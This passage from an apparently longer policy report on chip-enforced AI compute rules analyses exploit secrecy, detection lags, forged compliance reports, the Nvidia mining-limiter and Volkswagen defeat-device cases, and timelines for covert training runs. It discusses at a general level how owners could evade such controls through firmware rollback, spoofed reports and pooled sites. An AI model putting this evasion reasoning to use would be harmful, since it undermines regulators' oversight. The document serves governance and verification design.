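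They also found 21 flaws that had disappeared from the current version of a product because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, apparently without knowing about the flaw. If an AI chip's firmware were repaired by accident in this way, the new version would no longer have the flaw, but the maker would have no reason to raise the rollback counter, so an owner who knew about the flaw could go back to the old version and use it.

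Knowing that a flaw exists does not show whether attackers have already used it, either. *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*, by Dumitraș, describes research that he and Bilge published in 2012. Using data from 11 million computers, they identified 11 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure without anyone having realised it.

### How long private exploits stay secret

The best evidence on secrecy comes from Ablon and Bogart, because they obtained a working collection of private exploits, which outsiders almost never see. It came from a group they call BUSBY and held 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They think it is fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might have. By March 2016, outsiders had exposed 75 of the underlying flaws, and 66 were still secret in products that their makers maintained. Most of the others were in abandoned products, had disappeared when programmers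 rewrote the code, or were of uncertain status.

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long a secret lasts from the 127 exploits that had a known date of discovery and were either still secret or publicly exposed. Many were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out would have made secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

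The estimated median time that the exploits stayed secret was 5.07 years, and the average was 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84). A quarter stayed secret for no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. If AI chips stay in use for about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, a typical exploit would stay secret for longer than the chips are in use.

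Ablon and Bogart also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed under 1% of the stockpiled flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

When asked how their secret exploits usually came to an end, most exploit developers blamed ordinary changes to the code, and less often another researcher's discovery of the same flaw. None believed that a customer's use of an exploit had exposed it, although developers seldom learn what their customers do. Buyers generally insist on exclusive rights, presumably to keep the exploit secret for longer. A company or government that bought a method for unlocking AI chips would have the same reason to do so.

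Other evidence suggests shorter life spans. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in its data, and 21.9% of those for Android in 2016 and 2017, had more than one independent discoverer. But its data covered disclosed flaws, which are probably easier to find than those that exploit developers keep secret. A later RAND report found average life spans of about three years for flaws in IT infrastructure software, longer than for other kinds of software.

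Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a different doubt about the 2017 study. Ablon and Bogart counted how often flaws became public, but critics of government stockpiles want to know how often a rival state secretly finds the same flaw. The public count is closer to what a chip regulator needs, because the regulator learns nothing from a flaw that several owners know about but keep secret.

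The bigger problem is that the figures may not apply to AI chips. They come from one group, they are at least ten years old, and Ablon and Bogart warn that the data may not represent every type of product, including firmware and hardware. Cheap AI scanning of the kind *HoF-Bench* tested could expose privately known flaws sooner, at least if the maker runs it on its own code. A secret is also harder to keep when many people use it. Nvidia's customers had little reason to keep quiet when its mining limiter failed, but a company that unlocks 10,000 of its own chips has a strong reason to, and if the method is a program, only a few employees need to know about it.

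So the RAND average is probably too long for an AI chip exploit that passes from owner to owner. Several years seems quite possible for one that a single company keeps to itself. Even Brown's figure of one year would leave a lot of time for unlicensed training.

### The time between use, disclosure and repair

For a regulator, the more important interval is the detection lag, the time between the first use of a break and the regulator learning of it, because a secret exploit does no harm until someone uses it. Bilge and Dumitraș measured something similar, the time from the first recorded attack to public disclosure. For the 18 zero-day attacks in their data, it ranged from 19 days to 30 months, with a median of eight months. These are minimum figures, because attacks could have begun before the first one recorded. The delay could be measured only because 11 million computers had supplied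 data about activity on them, which chips that enforce rules without reporting would not do.

Attackers have become quicker since then. Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, found that in 2025 the first attack came an average of about seven days before a fix was released (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 2018, it came an average of 63 days after the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

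Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025. Attacks on 29% of them had begun by the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* gives the previous year's figure as 24% and reports Garrity's caution that some of these flaws were already public elsewhere, so not all were zero-days.

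Attackers also stay hidden longer where there is less monitoring. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM tool went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. They hid in network equipment that could not run the usual monitoring software. By the time anyone looked, organisations that kept records for the standard 90 days no longer had any record of how the attack began.

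Routers and other devices at the edge of a network are a closer match than office computers for an AI chip that enforces rules without reporting. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-day flaws that attackers used in 2025, including 14 in edge devices. They think 14 is probably an undercount because those devices are so hard to monitor.

When an owner disables a rule on its own chips, the people best placed to notice are the ones who did it, which leaves the regulator in a worse position than the organisations in these cases. An organisation with an intruder on its network wants to know, and in 52% of Mandiant's cases the organisation itself found the first evidence.

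A flaw can also stay hidden for months after an honest researcher finds it, because the researcher normally tells the maker first and keeps quiet while the maker prepares a fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives makers 120 days to repair a flaw. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Fixes for Google's Chrome browser came faster, with medians of 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

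However, more reports could mean longer queues. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI makes possible flaws easy to find, while the people who can check and repair them remain scarce. The regulator could be among the last to hear of a flaw unless the law requires the maker to tell it as soon as a report arrives.

### Would reports be any better?

The best argument against the obvious remedy, making the chips report, is that the same break might let an owner forge the reports. Someone who controls a chip's firmware may be able to switch off the rule and have the chip keep reporting that the rule is on. The regulator would then receive reports of compliance from chips that no longer enforce the rule. Volkswagen's diesel cars misled regulators in a similar way, with software that recognised an emissions test.

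The probabilities show how much this matters. Keep the 20% yearly chance of a break, and let q be the chance that a break also defeats the reports. Suppose that the reports always reveal a break if the owner can't forge them, and that they never raise a false alarm. After three years of clean reports, the chance that the rule still works is

0.512 / (0.512 + 0.488 × q)

| Chance that a break also defeats the reports (q) | Chance that the rule still works after three clean years |
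|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 100% | 51% |

If every break also defeats the reports, they give the regulator no more information than silence would. They do harm when the regulator trusts them too much. A regulator that puts q, the chance that a break also defeats the reports, at 10% when it is really 100% will be 91% confident in a rule that has only a 51% chance of working, and may cut back on inspections as a result. With chips that don't report, it would at least know that it lacked evidence about whether the rule was working.

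Reporting also adds software, which can itself have flaws. Charrier and colleagues counted 43 zero-day flaws in business technology for 2025, and 21 of them were in security and networking products.

Still, forging reports is harder than sending none. For as long as the cheating lasts, the false reports have to agree with one another, the owner's electricity bill and whatever else the regulator can see. If an exploit spreads to many owners, some of them will probably make mistakes, which is a reason to expect q to be below 100% even for a fairly crude reporting system.

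The objection holds for reports that depend on the same firmware as the rule. If one flaw can defeat both, the owner loses privacy and the regulator gains little. Reports are worth having to the extent that they fail independently of the rule, for example because they come from a different component with its own key or because someone outside the chip takes the measurement. A separate component can also have a flaw, but an owner would then need two breaks instead of one.

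## Two self-policing products that failed: Nvidia's mining limiter and Volkswagen's emissions software

No data-centre AI chip yet enforces a rule without reporting, so the four premises have to be tested on other products. Nvidia's mining limiter and Volkswagen's emissions software were both supposed to keep a mass-market product within a limit, and both failed across whole model ranges. Outsiders noticed Nvidia's own lapses within about a week, but regulators did not get their first solid warning about Volkswagen for more than five years.

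### The limit on mining

In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners were buying so many. Miners of Ethereum, a digital currency, earned coins by having their cards make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle. Miners call the speed of guessing the hash rate and measure it in millions of guesses a second (MH/s).

On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the RTX 3060, a gaming card due a week later, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Its driver, the program through which a computer operates the card, would recognise the mining calculation and slow it down. Nvidia launched a separate range of mining cards at the same time, so it also had a commercial interest in the limit. The announcement didn't mention the card reporting miners to anyone, so the limiter is a fair approximation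 of enforcement without reporting.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) predicted before the launch that miners would only need to hack one driver to remove the mining limit from every RTX 3060, which would be a class break. Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

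The limit held for less than a month before Nvidia itself broke it. In the second week of March, the company gave developers and Windows testers driver 470.05, which lacked much of the limiting code. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that the cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021) credited Japan's PC Watch with the first report of the failure, which two other hardware sites confirmed. Claims of a hack had circulated in the preceding days, but some came from miners of a different currency. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but by then anyone could pass on a copy.

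The failure was only partial. It affected Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the driver's other checks for mining still worked. Nvidia's repair covered only new cards, so existing cards could go on using the faulty driver indefinitely. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that RTX 3060s made from mid-May would refuse any driver older than a set version. He guessed that Nvidia had blown fuses in the new chips to do this, which would make it a form of rollback protection.

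In May, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia would extend the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and label them "Lite Hash Rate".

### How outsiders broke it

On 15 August 2021, the developers of the mining program NBMiner released a version that restored up to 70% of full mining speed on Nvidia's limited cards. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) listed four types of limited card then on sale. Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* noted that the new version also worked with Nvidia's latest drivers on both Windows and Linux, so updating the driver did not stop the bypass.

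In March 2022 Lapsus$, a hacking group that had stolen data from Nvidia, offered to sell what it said was a full bypass of the mining limiter for $1 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* (2022) doubted that even a large miner would pay, because free tools already recovered part of the lost mining speed and Ethereum would soon stop using graphics cards.

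On 7 May 2022, a little over 14 months after the limiter's launch, the mining software company NiceHash announced that its program could unlock the cards completely, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). Mann (2022), in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, listed six card types and noted that NiceHash had not revealed its method, presumably to make a repair harder. An independent test in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* supported the claim, with an RTX 3080 Ti going from 77 MH/s to about 108. Later that month NiceHash got the last two limited types to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

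About two weeks after the full unlock, Nvidia released driver 512.95, which restored the limit. One RTX 3060 mined at 25 MH/s with it, compared with 46 MH/s when unlocked. But Murtaza (2022) pointed out in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* that miners could keep using the old driver.

The limiter's last failure was apparently deliberate, and Nvidia never corrected that impression. Driver 522.25 came out on 12 October 2022, the date of the forum thread *NVIDIA GeForce 522.25 WHQL Drivers Released* (2022). By the next day, a Reddit user had noticed that his RTX 3080 Ti was mining at full speed with ordinary software. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes did not mention the change. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* added that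 a new Linux driver also lacked the limit. By then the limiter had little left to protect, because Ethereum had stopped using graphics cards on 15 September, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer also confirmed the change on its own test card.

| Failure | Who made it public | Time from release to public knowledge | Limited card types affected | Could Nvidia reverse it? |
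|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty driver, March 2021 | Hardware journalists | About a week | 1 | Only on newly made cards |
| 70% bypass, August 2021 | Its developers | Same day | At least 4 | Apparently not; partial bypasses still worked in March 2022 |
| Full unlock, May 2022 | NiceHash | Same day | 6, then 2 more at 90% | Only for owners who installed the new driver |
| Limit dropped, October 2022 | A Reddit user | About a day | All 8 | It was Nvidia's own change |

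The "same day" entries measure the time from the program's release, and nobody outside NBMiner or NiceHash knows how long either had been using its method privately. The table would also omit a large mining company that found its own bypass in 2021 and told no one. The detection lag is therefore known only roughly, and only for the two failures that Nvidia caused.

### Why people noticed

Mining programs display their hash rate. Owners knew what the number should be because Nvidia had published the size of the cut and had sold some of the same models without a limit a few months earlier. One person with one card could therefore find out within minutes that the rule had changed for the whole range, as someone did in October 2022.

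The companies that broke the limit also publicized it. In an announcement quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Now Offer 100% Crypto Mining*, NiceHash called its program the first to unlock the cards fully and promised users more profit. A rival, Kryptex, announced a similar unlock soon afterwards. The profit for each owner was modest, but it was enough to support a competitive market in bypasses. Smith put it at around $5 a day in March 2021 for an RTX 3060 without the limiter.

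Even with this publicity, Nvidia did not learn how the bypass worked or how many owners were using it. Claims of a bypass were also unreliable until someone with a card had tested them, because some were mistaken, like the reports in March 2021, and others came from criminals passing off malware as a full unlock.

An AI company that wanted to use forbidden computing power secretly would have no customers to attract by announcing its method, and an announcement would lead to a fix and probably an investigation. NiceHash could publish under its own name because the limit was Nvidia's sales policy, while a company that evaded a licence required by law would be admitting an offence. The AI company could measure its own chips as easily as any miner, so it would keep the results private and would not need other owners to confirm that the method worked.

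Some of these conditions might return if the method spread. A dealer in smuggled chips who offered to unlock them would have to tell buyers, and some would talk. Lapsus$ had to advertise publicly to look for one customer, but a seller who already knew a rich buyer would not need to.

A faulty update from the maker is the failure outsiders would be most likely to catch on an AI chip too. It would reach honest owners, and some would notice that their chips kept working after a licence ran out. It is less certain that they would tell the regulator. Journalists who had the card and the driver reported Nvidia's failure in March 2021, but few journalists have a data-centre chip.

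### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen's case differs from most of the limiter's history because the company deliberately defeated the rule while it still mattered, then lied about it. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that the US Clean Air Act requires carmakers to certify that their cars meet emission limits, and that every car sold needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The relevant limit for these cars was about 0.04 grams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. A laboratory measured NOx while the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

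Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 and found that they could not meet the NOx limit and still make a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that ran the emission controls fully when it recognised the published test sequence and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, and the company later pleaded guilty.

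About 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had the software. Scientific American reported that Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide. In the cost formula for a class break, F was the cost of a small engineering project and m was zero, since every car left the factory with the rule already disabled.

Even after certification, makers had to test cars again once they were sold, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither programme found a problem with the Volkswagens, and concludes that only non-standard testing could have revealed the software. The good results that the EPA kept receiving for these cars were all misleading.

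Volkswagen improved the cheat after the cars were on the road. According to the Justice Department, some cars developed hardware faults around 2012, and engineers suspected that the strain of running in test mode had caused them. In 2014 they changed the software so that the cars would spend less time in that mode and recognise a test more reliably. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars through an update, telling regulators and owners that it would improve durability and emissions. A chip maker would also repair a flaw through an official update, and an outsider might find it just as hard to tell a repair from a new cheat.

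### Three cars on the open road

The research that exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud was meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned it and expected diesels sold under the stricter American limits to prove the point. It hired a team at West Virginia University's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions, which ran the tests between March and May 2013, according to the center's own timeline (CAFEE, 2019). The contract was worth about $69,000, according to a talk by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

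For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on motorways, through Californian cities and up and down a mountain. One car exceeded the NOx limit by 15 to 35 times, and another by 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hills. The first two cars were also tested on rollers at California's test laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half the limit or less.

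On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the second car's emissions averaged six times the limit. The car met the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so it might have passed a shorter or gentler test.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the makers or accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising beyond the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens. Yacobucci identified a BMW that met the targets, which weakened any defence that the limit was impossible to meet.

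The study gave regulators a discrepancy without a cause, and Volkswagen used that gap. The team submitted its report on 15 May 2014. California and the EPA questioned the company and tested cars themselves, while Volkswagen offered innocent technical explanations and, in December, a voluntary recall. Its engineers admitted the truth to California on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report. (The Justice Department speaks of more than 18 months of obstruction, because it dates the study's publication to March 2014.)

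The full extent of the violations took even longer to emerge. The first official notice, on 18 September 2015, covered roughly 482,000 cars with the smaller engine. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency added larger diesels from model years 2014 to 2016 in November, and less than three weeks later Volkswagen admitted that its larger diesels had contained the software since 2009. Repairs were also slow. Regulators approved the first in January 2017, were still approving others in July 2018, and rejected one proposed for certain Passats.

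In principle, someone could have found the cheat by reading the cars' software. Contag, Li and colleagues later did that for two carmakers in *How They Did It*, but by then they knew what kind of thing to look for. They checked about 900 versions of engine firmware and found a possible cheat in more than 400, across eight years, according to CarNewsCafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes*.

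### Why one took days and the other years

| | Nvidia's limiter | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Who defeated the rule | Nvidia twice, software companies twice | The maker |
| Who gained from publicity | Sellers of mining software | No one involved in the cheat |
| What an outside test took | One card and a mining program | About $69,000 for a study of three cars |
| First use to first public warning | Days for Nvidia's drivers, unknown for the bypasses | More than five years |
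| Warning to confirmation | Days | Almost 16 months |

The Volkswagen figures count from 2008, when sales began. Depending on the month sales began, the cars had been on the road for about five and a half to six and a half years when the university submitted its report, and for about seven years or more when the company confessed.

The cost of measurement explains little of the difference. A road test cost far more than running a mining program, but $69,000 is trivial next to a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and any regulator could have paid for a test years earlier. Nobody had a reason to do so. Miners could see their cards' speed and earned less when it was limited, while drivers could not see NOx and lost nothing by emitting it. The people who knew about the software worked for Volkswagen. If the ICCT had chosen three other cars, the software could easily have gone undetected for longer.

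An AI company hiding unlicensed training has the same motive to keep quiet as Volkswagen had, and outsiders would find it harder to test. The West Virginia team could test a car on public roads without Volkswagen's cooperation. Outsiders can test a chip in a private data centre only if the owner lets them in, either by choice or because the law requires it, for example through inspections. A cheating chip maker would be easier to catch than a cheating owner, because a regulator could buy one of its chips and test it under conditions the maker had not planned for.

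The maker deserves attention because Nvidia and Volkswagen caused three of the five failures described here. In all three the software was official, so secure boot would have accepted it. Only Nvidia's first lapse seems to have been a simple mistake.

Neither case is much of a guide to how soon an AI chip's rule would fail. Nvidia's limiter ran partly in a driver on the owner's own computer, and hobbyists worldwide could experiment on cheap cards. A licence check in signed firmware, with a rollback counter from the start, might well last longer than 14 months. But the reward for breaking it could be far more than $5 a day. Nvidia has since tried something closer to the AI proposals. Tom's Hardware has reported limiters on both AI work and mining in the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for the Chinese market.

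The lags are also biased, probably downwards, because both cases became famous through exposure and the sample leaves out undiscovered failures. Other diesel cars suggest what such a sample misses. After Volkswagen confessed, researchers found excessive emissions from many other makers' cars, and ICCT (2025) estimates that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions are still on Europe's roads.

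## How long a failure may go unnoticed

The detection lags in the cases above ran from about a day to more than five years. Whether such a delay matters depends on what the owner of the freed chips can do in the meantime. A regulator who learns of a class break after six months has lost little if the harm takes two years, and may have lost everything if it takes three weeks. The regulator must then also check that the finding is true and do something about it. Enforcement is fast enough only if

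L + K + R < T

where L is the detection lag, K is the time to confirm the finding, R is the time to respond, and T is the time the violator needs to do the harm, counted from the first use of the break.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar condition in an economic model of two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. If one secretly carries on, the other must detect this and restart its own programme before the cheat catches up, unless the pause is due to end sooner. The model does not include confirmation, because every finding in it is true and public. But Gan notes that a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

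Confirming a failure can be slow. American regulators needed almost 16 months to get from the West Virginia road tests to Volkswagen's confession. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests escalating in steps when the signs are ambiguous, from requesting clarification to temporarily pausing the suspect machines. A pause would at least stop T from running out while the regulator investigates. Responding is also harder after a class break than after an ordinary violation, because refusing a licence has no effect on a chip that no longer checks for one, so someone has to go to the building or to court.

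### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the same problem for decades. Its inspectors check that no state has diverted material from civilian nuclear sites to make a bomb. The agency starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. It then sets a timeliness goal for detecting the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The 2001 edition of its glossary gives these figures:

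| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals differ because some materials are closer to a weapon than others. Metal needs little more than shaping, but irradiated fuel needs its plutonium separated out, and low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA may accept a longer delay where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

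Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds that the one-month goal exceeds the 7–10 days that metal would take, so inspectors could meet the goal and still be too late. He also finds that a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the agency to prepare a report and get it to the United Nations Security Council. In the terms of the condition above, the IAEA set L at about the value of T and left nothing for K and R. Cochran adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals require, because money is short and member countries resist.

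A chip regulator can use the same basic method, estimating how long the harm would take and working backwards to a deadline for detection. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of checking rules on large training runs would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. The strongest inspection systems he reviews have no known major failures. An earlier IAEA system, designed around the sites that states declared, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Smuggled chips would pose the same problem, because a detection deadline doesn't help if inspectors don't know the site exists.

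Detecting a failure in time is harder for chips than for plutonium. Inspectors can discover missing plutonium by measuring what is left, but a chip that has stopped enforcing its rule is still in its rack, so a count would find nothing wrong. A chip also needs no conversion, so it can run a permitted job in the morning and start a forbidden one that afternoon. And while the IAEA has kept its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms, the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

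The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the conversion times but defines detection time more flexibly, as the time available to detect a step on a path to a weapon. A chip regulator could similarly set each owner's deadline for detecting a failure according to how many chips the owner has.

### The time to a training limit

For a rule that limits the size of a training run, the time to harm is roughly

T = C / (N × r)

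Here C is the number of operations at which the run reaches the limit, N is the number of disabled chips working on it, and r is the number of useful operations each chip does per second. The deadline depends on how many disabled chips one violator can put to work on one run, not on the total number the break affects, which may be a million.

This example assumes a limit of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed that figure, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The example sets r at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40% of the 10^15 that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses for an H100. The 40% is an assumption that allows for the time chips spend waiting for data and for one another.

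With 10,000 chips, the run takes 10^26 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days. Suppose that confirmation and response together take 14 days, which the Volkswagen case suggests is optimistic. The regulator then has 275 days to detect the 10,000-chip run but only 15 to detect the 100,000-chip run. Random inspections would have to be intensive enough to meet that limit. Bilge and Dumitraș found a median lag of eight months for zero-day attacks, which would be just short enough to catch the smaller run but about seven months too long for the larger one.

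The H100 is no longer a current chip. SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis has about 440,000 newer Nvidia chips that together equal 1.112 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Each equals about 2.5 H100s, which puts r at about 10^15 if they are used as efficiently. Training runs have grown too. The largest known, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, and a regulator might prefer to set the limit there. The table gives the time to reach each limit and, in brackets, the days left for detection after subtracting the same 14 days. All of these figures are illustrative.

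| Chips in the run | H100, limit 10^26 | Current chip, limit 10^26 | Current chip, limit 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days (275) | 116 days (102) | 579 days (565) |
| 100,000 | 29 days (15) | 12 days (none) | 58 days (44) |
| 440,000 | 7 days (none) | 3 days (none) | 13 days (none) |

With 100,000 current chips and the lower limit, the run would finish before a 14-day response could stop it, even if the regulator learned of the break the moment someone used it. The same is true for any owner who can use more than about 83,000 current chips, and several companies can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five leading developers could each use between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. They need many of those to serve customers, but a company that put half a million of them into one run would reach 10^26 operations in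 under six days.

Developers usually work more slowly than that. A researcher from Epoch, commenting on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, wrote that recent large runs often take up to 90 days. But even a run that reached 5 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 90 days would pass 10^26 on day 18, leaving four days for detection. A violator who feared an inspection would also have a reason to hurry.

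A covert training run could instead use many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A single site with 5,000 H100s would need 579 days to reach 10^26 operations, so an inspector might give it low priority. Twenty such sites working together would need 29 days, or somewhat longer if the links between them were slow. Deadlines for each owner therefore make sense only if the regulator also considers which owners might be pooling their chips.

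### A deadline that keeps getting shorter

A regulator has to keep recalculating T. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the shortest time in which one site could reach a fixed limit halves just as often. The limit may also have to come down. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for dangerous abilities, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of what it was meant to cover. If C halves while N × r doubles, T falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

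Gan's model shows the same effect between countries. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After a year of compliance by both sides it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because each side's stock of computing power keeps growing while the gap between their models stays the same. Detecting a violation within ten months would therefore be soon enough if the cheating began in the first week of the agreement, but too late if it began a year later. The model's parameters are assumptions, many of them from a published scenario, so the downward trend is more informative than the exact figures.

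Raising the limit would lengthen T, but only by permitting larger models. Ansari relays Puri's warning that quite small models can be dangerous, and that a limit low enough to cover them would disrupt a lot of harmless research and business. Ansari concludes that limits on training computing will need continuous adjustment and, eventually, tests of what the models can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent the misuse of a fixed amount of computing, and describes verification more as a way to gain time for building defences.

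### Which rules can tolerate delay

How late is too late also depends on the rule. The lags below are inferences from how each kind of harm builds up.

| Rule | When the harm arrives | Tolerable detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| No resale to a banned buyer | Gradually, with every chip and every month | Months |
| Limit on training | Mostly when the run ends | Months for a small owner, days or less for a large one |
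| Emergency halt | Within days or hours of the order | None; the regulator must know of the break beforehand |

Evidence of resale is useful even when it arrives late. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch published this in September 2026, more than eight months after the period ended. By then a government could no longer stop those shipments, but it could still close the route.

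The harm grows faster than the number of chips, though, because the early chips keep running as more arrive. Suppose a banned buyer receives 1,000 H100s at the start of each month. The chips will have done 21,000 chip-months of work by the end of six months and 78,000 by the end of twelve, so doubling the lag nearly quadruples the computing. At the 40% rate used above, the total passes the training limit of 10^26 operations in the fourteenth month, so a buyer who had put all of it into one model would have broken that limit too.

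A training limit has a more definite deadline, but a late response may still help. Shavit notes that a model's measured error falls at best logarithmically with extra computing, and so thinks that missing a run of less than twice the limit may have limited consequences. If a run passes the limit after 29 days and continues, a response two days later may therefore still be worth making. Shavit also suggests setting the inspectors' trigger at a fraction of the real limit, so that they can find proof before the run reaches it. Under a licensing rule, inspectors might be able to act even sooner, since the law could make disabling the licence check an offence from the first day.

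A hidden class break damages an emergency halt more than any other rule. With Petrie's example licence, even a working scheme could take almost six days to stop every chip. If the scheme is broken, the regulator finds out only when the chips keep running, and must then confirm the break and respond. It needs to know before the emergency, and nobody can predict when that will be. If the chance of such an emergency is 5% in any year (an illustrative figure), the chance that one happens while a break is hidden is about 3% if the break stays hidden for eight months and 23% if it stays hidden for five years.

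### Harm that nobody can reverse

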